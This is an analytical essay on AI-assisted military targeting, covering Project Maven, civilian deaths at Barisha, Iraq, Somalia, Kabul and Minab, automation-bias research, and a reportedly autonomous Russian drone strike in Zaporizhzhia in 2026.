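By 2017, American drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Much of the public history of the Pentagon's response, Project Maven, comes from Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*. According to Kraus's review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026), Marine Colonel Drew Cukor conceived the project, and a colleague of his paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a specific object appeared. The demonstration impressed Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, who approved the project in April 2017 and wanted it in the field by the end of the year.

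Maven's vision models detect objects. Manson told the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, about an early presentation that used a James Bond chase through a market. Labels such as "motorbike", "vehicle" and "basket" appeared as the objects came into view. "It is simply just identifying what is in front of you," she said. An analyst can learn from such a label that the picture contains a vehicle, but not who is driving it or why.

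At first, units added Maven's detections to the software they already used to watch drone video. From 2018 Cukor also worked with Palantir, a data-analysis company, and others on a separate platform, which became the Maven Smart System. It combines the detections with radar data, intercepted signals and other intelligence, and shows the results on a map. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Manson described "a map of war with white dots", with information on elevation, coordinates, what is there and whether it is friendly or hostile. A camera can seldom show whose side a truck is on, so other intelligence or a human presumably has to supply that. The name "Maven" covers both the vision models and the platform that displays their output. The army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the platform as a direct aid to targeting in 2020, the year after Barisha.

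The main gain from Maven is speed. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, describes a test in which Maven detected a man in less than a second, while a human observer needed 40 seconds to notice him. During the war in Ukraine, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to find "points of interest" for Ukrainian forces, and on the busiest day it sent them 267. One officer in the book recalls rapidly agreeing with the software: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

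The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had taken over much of Maven. Vice Admiral Whitworth, then the agency's head, put Maven's capacity in 2025 at 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation by Airwars, which records civilian deaths from air strikes, cites the figure. One person handling all of these decisions would have 3.6 seconds for each. At that pace, a human check could become as cursory as it was in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

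### The van on the road through Barisha

The helicopters had come for Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, whose compound was in the village. Two cousins, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, were driving their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat home in an olive-green van. Barakat is the only survivor, and NPR (2019) published his account that December. He said the three had been working at an olive press, the shortest way to his village led through Barisha, and they knew nothing of the raid. When the first shots hit the van, they fled. Barakat was holding a wounded friend when the helicopter fired again, killing both cousins and tearing off Barakat's hand.

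Some physical evidence supports parts of his story. A former Pentagon official who examined photographs of the shrapnel thought it came from Hydra-70 rockets, which US military helicopters fire. The Zomia Center, which advocates for victims of military strikes, has receipts showing that Barakat was taking olives to a press in the days before the strike. None of this proves that the men were civilians, but the military has not produced evidence that they were fighters.

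The military's version comes from statements to reporters and a secret Pentagon assessment from June 2020. NPR sued for the assessment and based *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) on the redacted copy it received. According to the assessment, at 11:26 p.m. troops saw the van approach a crossroads where they had fought combatants moments earlier. The van turned towards the compound, with ground troops about 344 metres ahead, and drove 165 metres along the road without American forces trying to stop it.

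At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots across the road about 15 metres in front of the van, then hit the van as it kept going. NPR calculated that even at 15 miles an hour the driver would have had two or three seconds to react in the dark. Driving the 165 metres at that speed would have taken about 25 seconds, which might have left time for an earlier warning. The troops had also fired two volleys near the village at the start of the raid to keep people indoors, but Barakat said he saw no such warning.

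US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, concluded that the men were "enemy combatants". According to the command's spokesman in NPR's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020), the van accelerated towards the helicopter after the warning shots, and the men then ran towards the compound without raising their hands. He acknowledged that the men had not opened fire and that the military had found no evidence of weapons. A pilot had taken secondary explosions as a sign that the van carried munitions, but the command could not establish what had exploded.

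An analyst recommended adding a top-secret annex on why the men counted as combatants, "if the existing intelligence so supports". In 2023 Central Command found no record that anyone had written one. Its investigators had not spoken to Barakat, and it rejected the claim of civilian deaths as not credible. That year the Pentagon said it was looking into a request to reopen the case, but it never released the results of a second review, according to Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), an analysis for Airwars.

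Shabibi, relying on Manson's book, also connects Maven to the strike. In his account, most American surveillance was pointed at the compound when Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in the attack. NPR's reports on the Pentagon's inquiry don't mention AI. *Point, click, destroy* also describes the military using Maven in the raid, but it is a review of the same book, so it isn't independent confirmation.

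Shabibi treats the vehicle Maven detected as Barakat's van. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, called the van "one of the vehicles that displayed hostile intent", so there may have been other such vehicles. If Maven detected one of those instead, Maven may have had no part in the cousins' deaths.

### Wrong label or unwanted attention

If Maven labelled the van "vehicle", the label was right. The military's reasons for the attack were that the van and the men approached, kept going after the warning shots and then ran towards the compound. People judged these movements to be a threat within a minute or so. Three years before Manson's book came out, Larry Lewis, an expert on civilian casualties at the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), a US research organisation, told NPR that this looked like misidentification, in which forces mistake a civilian vehicle or person for a threat.

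The software could still have contributed to it. Shabibi writes that Maven enabled the military to recognise enemy personnel and vehicles. If the troops saw a label that meant "enemy", it may have influenced how they interpreted the van's movements. A neutral label could have had some of the same effect, because a vehicle that gets close to a raid before anyone notices it is alarming whatever its label. Nobody has reported a wrong label, so Maven seems more likely to have drawn attention to the van than to have mislabelled it. To settle the question, the Pentagon would have to release the label, the time of the detection and what the commander saw or heard about the detection.

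The time matters because, according to the assessment, troops were already watching the van at 11:26. This fits Manson's account if Maven had detected the van a little earlier and someone had passed on the alert. The troops could have tried to stop the van without shooting at it if they had several minutes' notice, but a few seconds' notice would only have hurried them.

A correct detection can also lead to a wrongful death. Suppose soldiers mistakenly attack one in 20 of the civilian vehicles they notice near a raid. If they notice 20 of the 60 civilian vehicles in the area, they attack one. If software shows them all 60 and labels each correctly, they attack three, but the detector would still get a perfect score if tested alone.

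### A parked car in Iraq

The US military first publicly linked Maven to particular strikes in February 2024. On the night of 2 February, American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, after a drone attack on a US base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg, "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats." One of that night's strikes hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student a few metres away.

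The Pentagon accepted that it had killed a civilian. *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* dates the first admission to late 2024, when an official report found it "more likely than not" that two civilians had died. A review in the summer of 2025 acknowledged one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as al-Rawi. His family has a letter of condolence from January 2025 that gives no account of the strike.

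Airwars and The Independent, a British newspaper, asked Central Command whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson replied that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. Both statements could be true if nobody recorded which strikes relied on Maven, but the lack of any indication would then be weak evidence that this strike did not. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and reports that they have not examined the technology used to choose targets.

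It is also unclear what kind of error led to al-Rawi's death. If the car belonged to a militia, any label it was given may have been correct, and the error was missing or disregarding a man standing near it. If the car was civilian, a person or a model had misidentified it. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has since created a standard notice for AI-generated intelligence products. This could make later strikes easier to trace, provided the notice stays with the target until the order to attack.

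### The published accuracy figures

The accuracy figures that journalists quote for Maven date from 2024 and are roughly 60% for Maven and 84% for human analysts, with Maven falling below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Military Times repeated them in a 2026 article about the missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, attributing them to the Pentagon through a 2024 Bloomberg report. Airwars lists snow, dense foliage and decoys among the things that hinder Maven, and says its accuracy can fall "below 30%" in desert terrain such as western Iraq. Neither article gives a separate figure for snow.

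Neither article defines "accuracy". If it means recall, Maven misses four in ten of the objects it should find, and an analyst may catch some of them. If it means precision, four in ten of its detections are wrong. Neither measure gives the false-positive rate for civilian vehicles. The figures also compare the software alone with people alone, but in decision support an analyst is supposed to check the software's detections. The error rate of the two together could be lower than that of either alone, or close to the software's if the analyst accepts the detections without checking them.

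The 2026 publications add only older figures. Kraus, citing Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were incorrect, which means their precision was below 50%. *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of Shabibi's analysis by the news site Bot Mutiny, reports from the same book that the first generation of models scored below 30%, and at times below 10%, in new terrain with uncertain conditions.

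Vision models have improved since then, and 60% may well be too low for Maven today. The official statements from 2025 that Airwars cites cover speed and the number of users, which had more than quadrupled since the strikes of February 2024, but they don't include a new accuracy figure.

### Somalia before and after December 2017

Since single strikes are so hard to trace, Shabibi looked at totals. According to Manson, Maven arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia that US special forces used. Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007, which allowed a comparison of the two years before that month with the two years after it. Bot Mutiny gives the results, except for the last row, which is simple division:

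| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from there being more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about nine in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, but with numbers this small the difference could be chance.

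The larger difficulty is that US policy in Somalia changed in the same year. According to The Intercept (2020), President Trump designated parts of the country "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017. This removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more.

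General Thomas Waldhauser, then the commander of US forces in Africa, said the looser rules let the military attack targets faster, according to The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*. The article also quotes a man who had worked in Afghanistan, where a strike normally had to meet five conditions, and who found fewer conditions in Africa. Such changes could have produced more strikes, and more deaths per strike, without any AI.

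The comparison is also hard to interpret because the rules changed nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period covers both strict and loose rules. The military also made little use of Maven at first. Kraus reports that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help they later found it useful at times, and during one raid an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. Without knowing when the operators began to rely on Maven, nobody can say how many of the 153 strikes it could have influenced.

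A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes under the same rules that did not, but only the Pentagon could supply the data. The Intercept's version of the analysis, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, concedes that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible" without such disclosure. Its title, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is accurate but could lead readers to infer that AI caused the rise. The article makes the narrower claim that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is fair given these numbers, although the comparison could not have shown whether Maven raised or lowered the death toll. Palantir replied that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war".

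### Software that looks for civilians

People who worked on Maven have long argued that it would save lives. A US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021 without any help from Maven, and one team member claimed they would have lived if the project had not been delayed. Another told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human", which is hard to reconcile with the figures of 60% for the machine and 84% for the humans. A Google engineer who had opposed her company's part in Maven complained that people who promise to save lives "don't really specify how".

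Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, do specify how. Lewis is the expert who later commented on Barisha, and the two draw on CNA's analysis of several thousand real incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. They suggest four functions as a start:

- an alert when other people appear near a target, because a crew that is concentrating on the target may miss them
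- a comparison of the latest images with the ones behind the estimate of civilian harm, to catch changes such as additional vehicles near a building
- a warning that the crew is no longer tracking the same vehicle, for instance because it has confused a civilian car with the one it was following
- recognition of protective symbols such as the red cross and red crescent, which the Australian armed forces have already tried in field experiments.

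An alert of the first kind might have saved al-Rawi, if he was visible from the air and the crew still had time to call off the strike. None of the four would obviously have helped at Barisha, where the troops had seen the van and the dispute is over what its occupants intended. Software could have helped there mainly by detecting the van early enough for the troops to stop it safely.

Protective functions can tolerate a less accurate model than targeting can. If the software wrongly reports a civilian near a target, the crew loses some time and looks again, but if it wrongly labels a civilian truck as military, people may die. A detector that is right 60% of the time could be useful for warnings and still be unfit to propose targets. However, crews would learn to ignore a detector that often gave false alarms, and they might take the absence of an alert as proof that nobody was there. If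 the model misses many people, that assumption could make a strike more dangerous than it would be without the software.

Kraus considers it easy to see how AI could save lives by spotting civilians, but notes that more efficient targeting could also lead commanders to order more strikes. Total deaths could then rise even if each strike killed fewer people. For example, if software cut deaths per strike by a third and the number of strikes doubled, total deaths would rise by a third.

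Lewis and Ilachinski accept that no technology will eliminate the risk to civilians, and point out that a precision weapon does not protect civilians whom the attackers have mistaken for a military target. They mainly doubt whether armed forces want tools for reducing civilian harm, since they see no military choosing equipment for its value in doing so. In early 2026 the Pentagon cut the staff of its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90%, and Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties went from ten people to one, according to Military Times.

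## Kabul 2021 and Minab 2026, two wrong targets with no proven machine-vision error

An American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed ten civilians. The official findings describe errors by people. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two missiles hit a school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people. The planners used Maven, which relied on a database entry that had been wrong for years, but nobody has shown that a vision model mislabelled the school. Some commentators have blamed AI for both attacks.

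### A white Corolla in Kabul

Three days before the Kabul strike, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. US forces had intelligence that Islamic State's Afghan branch would attack again using a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in Kabul. On the morning of 29 August, analysts watching drone video saw a white Corolla stop at a building they associated with the group, and they followed the car for about eight hours.

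The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. He spent the day running errands and driving colleagues, and in the afternoon he and others loaded containers into the car. The analysts mistook these for explosives, but New York Times reporters later found that they held water Ahmadi was taking home. After he pulled into his family's courtyard, a drone fired a missile that killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. As at Barisha, the military at first cited a secondary explosion as evidence of a bomb. It admitted its mistake on 17 September.

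That November, Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force inspector general, announced that his review had found no violation of the law. He attributed the deaths to errors in execution, combined with breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) also sees confirmation bias in the 2015 American strike on an Afghan medical facility, which killed at least 42 people.

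A worked example with invented numbers shows how the bias can turn weak evidence into near certainty. Suppose analysts start out thinking there is a 10% chance that a car belongs to a bomber, which is odds of 1 to 9. They then see three things: a stop at an office, a bag changing hands and men carefully loading containers. If each is only slightly more likely with a bomber than with an aid worker, by a factor of 4/3, the odds become

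$$\frac{1}{9} \times \left(\frac{4}{3}\right)^3 \approx 0.26$$

which is a probability of about 21%. Analysts who already expect a bomb may treat each observation as four times as likely with a bomber. The odds then rise to 64/9, or about 7 to 1, and the probability to 88%, although an aid worker could easily have done all three things.

Said recommended procedures to counter this bias in the teams that direct strikes, such as having someone challenge the others' interpretation. He also found that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch, though a viewer could easily have missed the child. The software alert that Lewis and Ilachinski proposed for people near a target might have warned the crew in those two minutes, if its model could detect a child that they had overlooked.

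Said's public findings describe people following a car because of an intelligence report and then misjudging what they saw. The findings don't support the claim, made in some later commentary, that an algorithm flagged the car. Manson's book also says that Maven played no part in the strike. Said's full report is classified, so the public record can't rule out every use of software, but the known errors can be explained without it. A detector that labelled the scene "car", "person" and "container" would have been right, and no drone camera can show what is inside a closed container.

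### The school at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. A dividing wall and a separate entrance were added in 2016, according to ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), which relies on a New York Times report. Satellite images analysed in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) suggest the work was complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

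Counts of the dead at Minab differ. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the city's prosecutor put the toll at 156, including 120 schoolchildren, while independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran put it at more than 150, including about 120 children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Figures from the first weeks were higher. Iranian officials claimed between 168 and 180 deaths, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026), which noted that the US government had confirmed no toll. ARY News gave 168 pupils and 14 teachers, and Crootof, writing in April, gave at least 175 people. The later counts agree closely on the number of children, and the differences don't affect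 how the school became a target.

### A correct note in the wrong system

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which the US military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached the commanders. The school's entry still described a Revolutionary Guard facility.

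The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a summary of American newspaper reports, describes the official database, MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to it. An automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data for Syria was already 10 or 20 years out of date.

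Staff reviewed the Minab building several times without correcting its entry. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery they used was seven years old. If that is exact, the pictures date from about 2019, when the wall, the entrance and the painted playground were already there, so the age of the imagery alone would not explain the error. The reviewers may have had pictures that showed the changes but no older ones to compare them with, or they may have checked only whether the buildings were still standing.

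Other checks could have caught the mistake. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. US doctrine also includes an optional step, target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip this step for the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone did it for Minab. The Pentagon's much-reduced civilian-harm staff did not review the site. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told the Los Angeles Times that such reviews had become routine in recent years, though not mandatory. They could not say whether one would have raised doubts about the school.

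Minab is a poor example of a perception error because a person noticed that the site had changed and recorded it in the 2019 note. A perfect vision model would have made no difference if its output had been stored in the same unconnected tool.

### Whether AI chose the target

The claim that AI chose the school can mean several things, and the evidence differs for each. No official or journalist has produced evidence that a vision model labelled the building as military, and the building's military classification was years older than the planning for the war.

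There is stronger evidence for a second version, that Maven recommended the site as a target. In September 2026, officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told the Los Angeles Times that staff had entered the site into Maven, still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, along with other potential targets. It became one of the recommended targets for the first day. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In earlier conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes.

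If a site is labelled as a naval facility of the Guard, a ranking program used to find targets whose destruction would cripple Iran's navy should rank it highly. The error is in the label, and a faster process gives people less time to discover it.

Albergotti (2026) had already reported in March that AI was not responsible, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, for the news site Semafor. His sources were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, so this was not an official on-the-record denial. They said that the compound had probably come from a list of targets that the US had compiled over decades, and that the military used AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets. By this account, people had missed the changes in the satellite images, and had either missed the public information about the school or failed to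 add it to the database.

The September account also attributes the original error to people, but it contradicts the broader conclusion that AI had no part in the strike. It deserves more weight because its sources had worked on the investigation, although they too are anonymous and the Pentagon has not published the evidence. The sources said that some staff at Central Command had relied too much on the AI in Maven and had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why the staff expected this. A Palantir spokesperson said that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. A person familiar with the matter said that after the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it.

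A third version concerns Claude, Anthropic's language model, which the military used inside Maven. According to earlier reports cited by The Decoder, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. About that many targets were hit in the first 24 hours, so the school could well have been among Claude's suggestions, but neither The Decoder nor the Los Angeles Times says it was. Even if it was, Claude may have relied on the same false entry as everyone else.

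Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made the original mistake, because software can compare satellite images pixel by pixel and search public records. Such a comparison could plausibly have detected the new wall and entrance. But in the procedure his sources describe, human reviewers pass a site to computer vision only after noticing an anomaly. It is unclear whether anyone requested a comparison for Minab, and reviewers who noticed nothing would have had no reason to. The software would have to check every target by default, using recent images, to catch errors that people miss.

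### The UN findings and the unpublished report

The UN mission concluded in September 2026 that there were reasonable grounds to believe the US had committed a war crime at Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack. It found that the school was clearly identifiable as a civilian object and saw no evidence of military use. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission considered the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target more than negligent. It believed the US knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly.

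The mission also says the US relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and did not adequately verify it. The Los Angeles Times account doesn't mention a commander. The two explanations are compatible, since an outdated entry could have made a report about a commander seem believable. But if there was such a report, correcting the database entry might not have prevented the strike.

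The US has not publicly accepted responsibility, although ARY News said in March that it had. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the Pentagon's report had been nearly complete for months. In October 2026, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold it at least until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said the investigation was still under way. Without the report, outsiders can't check how Maven ranked the school or what its users saw on screen.

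### How often people choose the wrong target

Kabul and Minab belong to a larger pattern of human error. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. In the other half, many of the victims were presumably near a correctly identified target. The study also found that as special operations missions harmed civilians less often, more of them succeeded. This is evidence against the idea that armed forces must accept more civilian deaths to be effective.

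The figure of one half is a useful baseline. It is the share of harmful incidents that began with a misidentification, not an error rate for human observers. If 50 of 100 harmful incidents were due to misidentification, the observers' false-positive rate would still depend on how many civilian vehicles they had correctly left alone, which could be 500 or 50,000. Comparing the figure with a vision model's false-positive rate therefore cannot show whether the model is safer or more dangerous than a person.

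"Misidentification" also includes errors of judgement like the one in Kabul, which a better vision model would not prevent. If the analysts had recorded what the observers thought they saw, readers could count how many of the 2,000 incidents began with someone failing to recognise an object.

### Approving a machine's label

Automation bias is people's tendency to defer to a machine's output even when their job is to check it. It can lead them to follow a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning. The staff who expected Maven to flag stale intelligence seem to have made the second kind of error.

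Crootof gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. In her account, the ship's Aegis combat system marked the airliner with the icon of a fighter jet, and the crew accepted this despite contradictory data. The Navy's investigation at the time found instead that Aegis had worked as designed and that the crew, under stress and expecting an attack, had misread correct data. For instance, they reported that the airliner was descending when it was climbing. On that reading, the Vincennes case resembles the Kabul strike more than a case of excessive trust in a machine.

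An experiment with doctors provides clearer evidence, because the researchers controlled which labels were wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 breast X-rays into standard categories of suspicion. Each image came with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions for the first ten images were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The radiologists chose the correct category this often:

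| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the best group gave the wrong answer in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. These were trained people who could see the image and faced no enemy.

The results give a rough idea of how a human check might work with Maven, whose published accuracy was about 60%, against 84% for human analysts. If an analyst, like the very experienced radiologists, is right 82% of the time when the software is right and 46% when it is wrong, the combined accuracy is 0.6 × 0.82 + 0.4 × 0.46, or about 68%, which is worse than the analyst working alone. With the inexperienced group's figures it is 56%, slightly worse than the software alone. Labelling vehicles differs from reading X-rays, so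 the true figures could be quite different. But the calculation shows that an analyst checking the software's labels could be less accurate than one working alone.

Having analysts judge an image before they see the machine's label may not stop them deferring to it. Holbrook and colleagues tested something similar in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Volunteers in a simulated drone mission briefly saw a series of images marked as enemy or civilian, then had to recall which mark one of them had carried and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, the volunteers changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level expected by chance. They were not soldiers and had only a fleeting memory to go on, so it was not foolish to defer to a machine they wrongly assumed was competent.

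An analyst's first judgement is therefore useful only if it is not discarded when the machine's label differs. A system could record that judgement before showing the label, and send any case where the two differ to a second analyst who has seen neither. This would take time and, at Maven's stated capacity of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, far more analysts.

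## The Zaporizhzhia drone of 2026 and what its captured computer revealed

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, and killed three civilians. Ukrainian officials and experts say the drone's software chose the exact target, with no analyst to approve or reject the choice. Its designers had apparently trained it to look for propane tanks, so it may not have misidentified anything. Investigators could read terrain images and code on the drone's computer module, which was unencrypted. No published account describes them recovering the model's parameters, which would be the most useful part for anyone trying to fool it.

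### The strike on 6 July

Most of the public information comes from a New York Times investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). Other outlets mainly summarised it, so they do not independently confirm its findings.

The drone was a Molniya, a mass-produced fixed-wing drone that resembles a model aeroplane. According to Kramer, operators programmed it to fly to a petrol station, where the software would choose what to hit, most likely propane tanks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that before reaching the station, it failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

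The drone was one of a group of about six, according to Antena 3's *Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian account of the same investigation. Ukrainian air-defence experts say Russia began test flights of AI-guided Molniyas in May, a few months after it started testing self-targeting software on another fixed-wing drone, the V2U. Local officials told Kramer that the tests in Zaporizhzhia were aimed at military recruitment centres and at petrol stations' pumps and propane tanks. It isn't clear why Russia chose these targets.

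A drone without an antenna can't send back its results, but the Russians have other ways to get them. They often fly reconnaissance drones that can film a strike, and Ukrainians believe that spies in the city report the damage. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, expects the Russians to find and correct the software's errors, according to *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*.

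### How strong the evidence for autonomy is

Ukrainian commanders first suspected the drones were autonomous because they had no antennas but carried Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. Officials also said none of the drones in the group was sending radio signals. Investigators then examined an unencrypted module and found terrain images, along with code that, they said, showed what types of target the drone had learned to recognise.

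None of these findings is conclusive alone. As Antena 3 points out, a drone without an antenna could be following a programmed route, as autopilots have done for decades. The article adds that such a drone would not need an Nvidia chip, which is true if it flies by coordinates. But a drone that navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored terrain images also needs a capable computer, and it could carry the same module and images without choosing a target.

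The module doesn't rule out a human operator either. The Moldovan report *Cipuri americane NVIDIA, descoperite în rachetele și dronele rusești*, from Deschide.md, lists at least four types of Russian weapon that contain a Jetson Orin. One is the V2U, which has a two-way link over mobile phone networks. In some V2U tests, a person picked the object and the V2U only locked onto it.

The findings fit three possible ways of using the drone as follows:

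| Finding | Programmed route, camera used only for navigation | Operator picks the target in flight | Software picks the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No antenna or radio signals | Fits | Hard to explain | Fits |
| Camera and Nvidia module | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Stored terrain images | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Code that lists types of target | Hard to explain | Fits | Fits |

Only the last column fits all four, so the case for autonomy depends on both the missing radio link and the code. An operator could also steer a drone through a fibre-optic cable, without an antenna or radio signals, but that would normally leave a spool or cable in the wreckage, and none of the accounts mentions either.

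Another possibility, between a programmed route and autonomous target selection, is that someone loaded a picture of the particular tanks before launch and the software only had to find them. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the drone was "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects", which could describe either this or autonomous selection. The officials said the drone had learned to recognise types of target, which points more towards selection by class. The code could settle the question, but nobody has published it.

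The physical evidence that outsiders have seen comes from other drones. Ukrainian officials showed Kramer's team the debris of two AI-guided drones that had failed to explode. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules inside were Jetson Orins. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by a Russian news site, notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the original article.

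The accounts also differ on where the readable module came from. Kramer refers to the chip "in the Zaporizhzhia attack", while Tom's Hardware says investigators read modules from both this attack and intact test drones. The Insider says only that experts had found Jetson modules in the wreckage of other Russian drones. A module could still be readable after an explosion, but an unexploded drone is a more likely source. If the data came from another Molniya, it shows what that drone was looking for, and the conclusion about 6 July depends on both drones having carried the same software.

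Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Rzeczpospolita presents her assessment as conditional on the findings being confirmed, which is more careful than the headlines that announced a first. Her claim covers only Russian drones and civilian deaths. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report that a Ukrainian manufacturer had confirmed an earlier case. Two years earlier, ten quadcopters had flown towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and they reportedly killed two Russian soldiers.

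Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said Ukraine has since tested a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea. He said the drones attacked fuel depots and military equipment and killed no civilians. That claim, too, comes only from the side that ran the tests.

Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, later said that Ukrainian forces were detecting dozens of these Molniyas a day in the Zaporizhzhia sector, according to UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*. He described drones that navigate by landmarks and carry out tasks without constant contact with an operator. A drone that emits no signals in flight could be doing either of these things, whether or not it also chooses its own target, so the daily count probably includes some drones whose software nobody has examined.

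### A correct label for a civilian object

If the Ukrainian account is right, the drone would have correctly labeled its target a "propane tank" had it reached the station and dived at one. A test of the detector would count this as a success, and the confusion matrix would show no error. The fault would lie in the class list and in the rule to attack objects of that class, both of which people wrote before launch.

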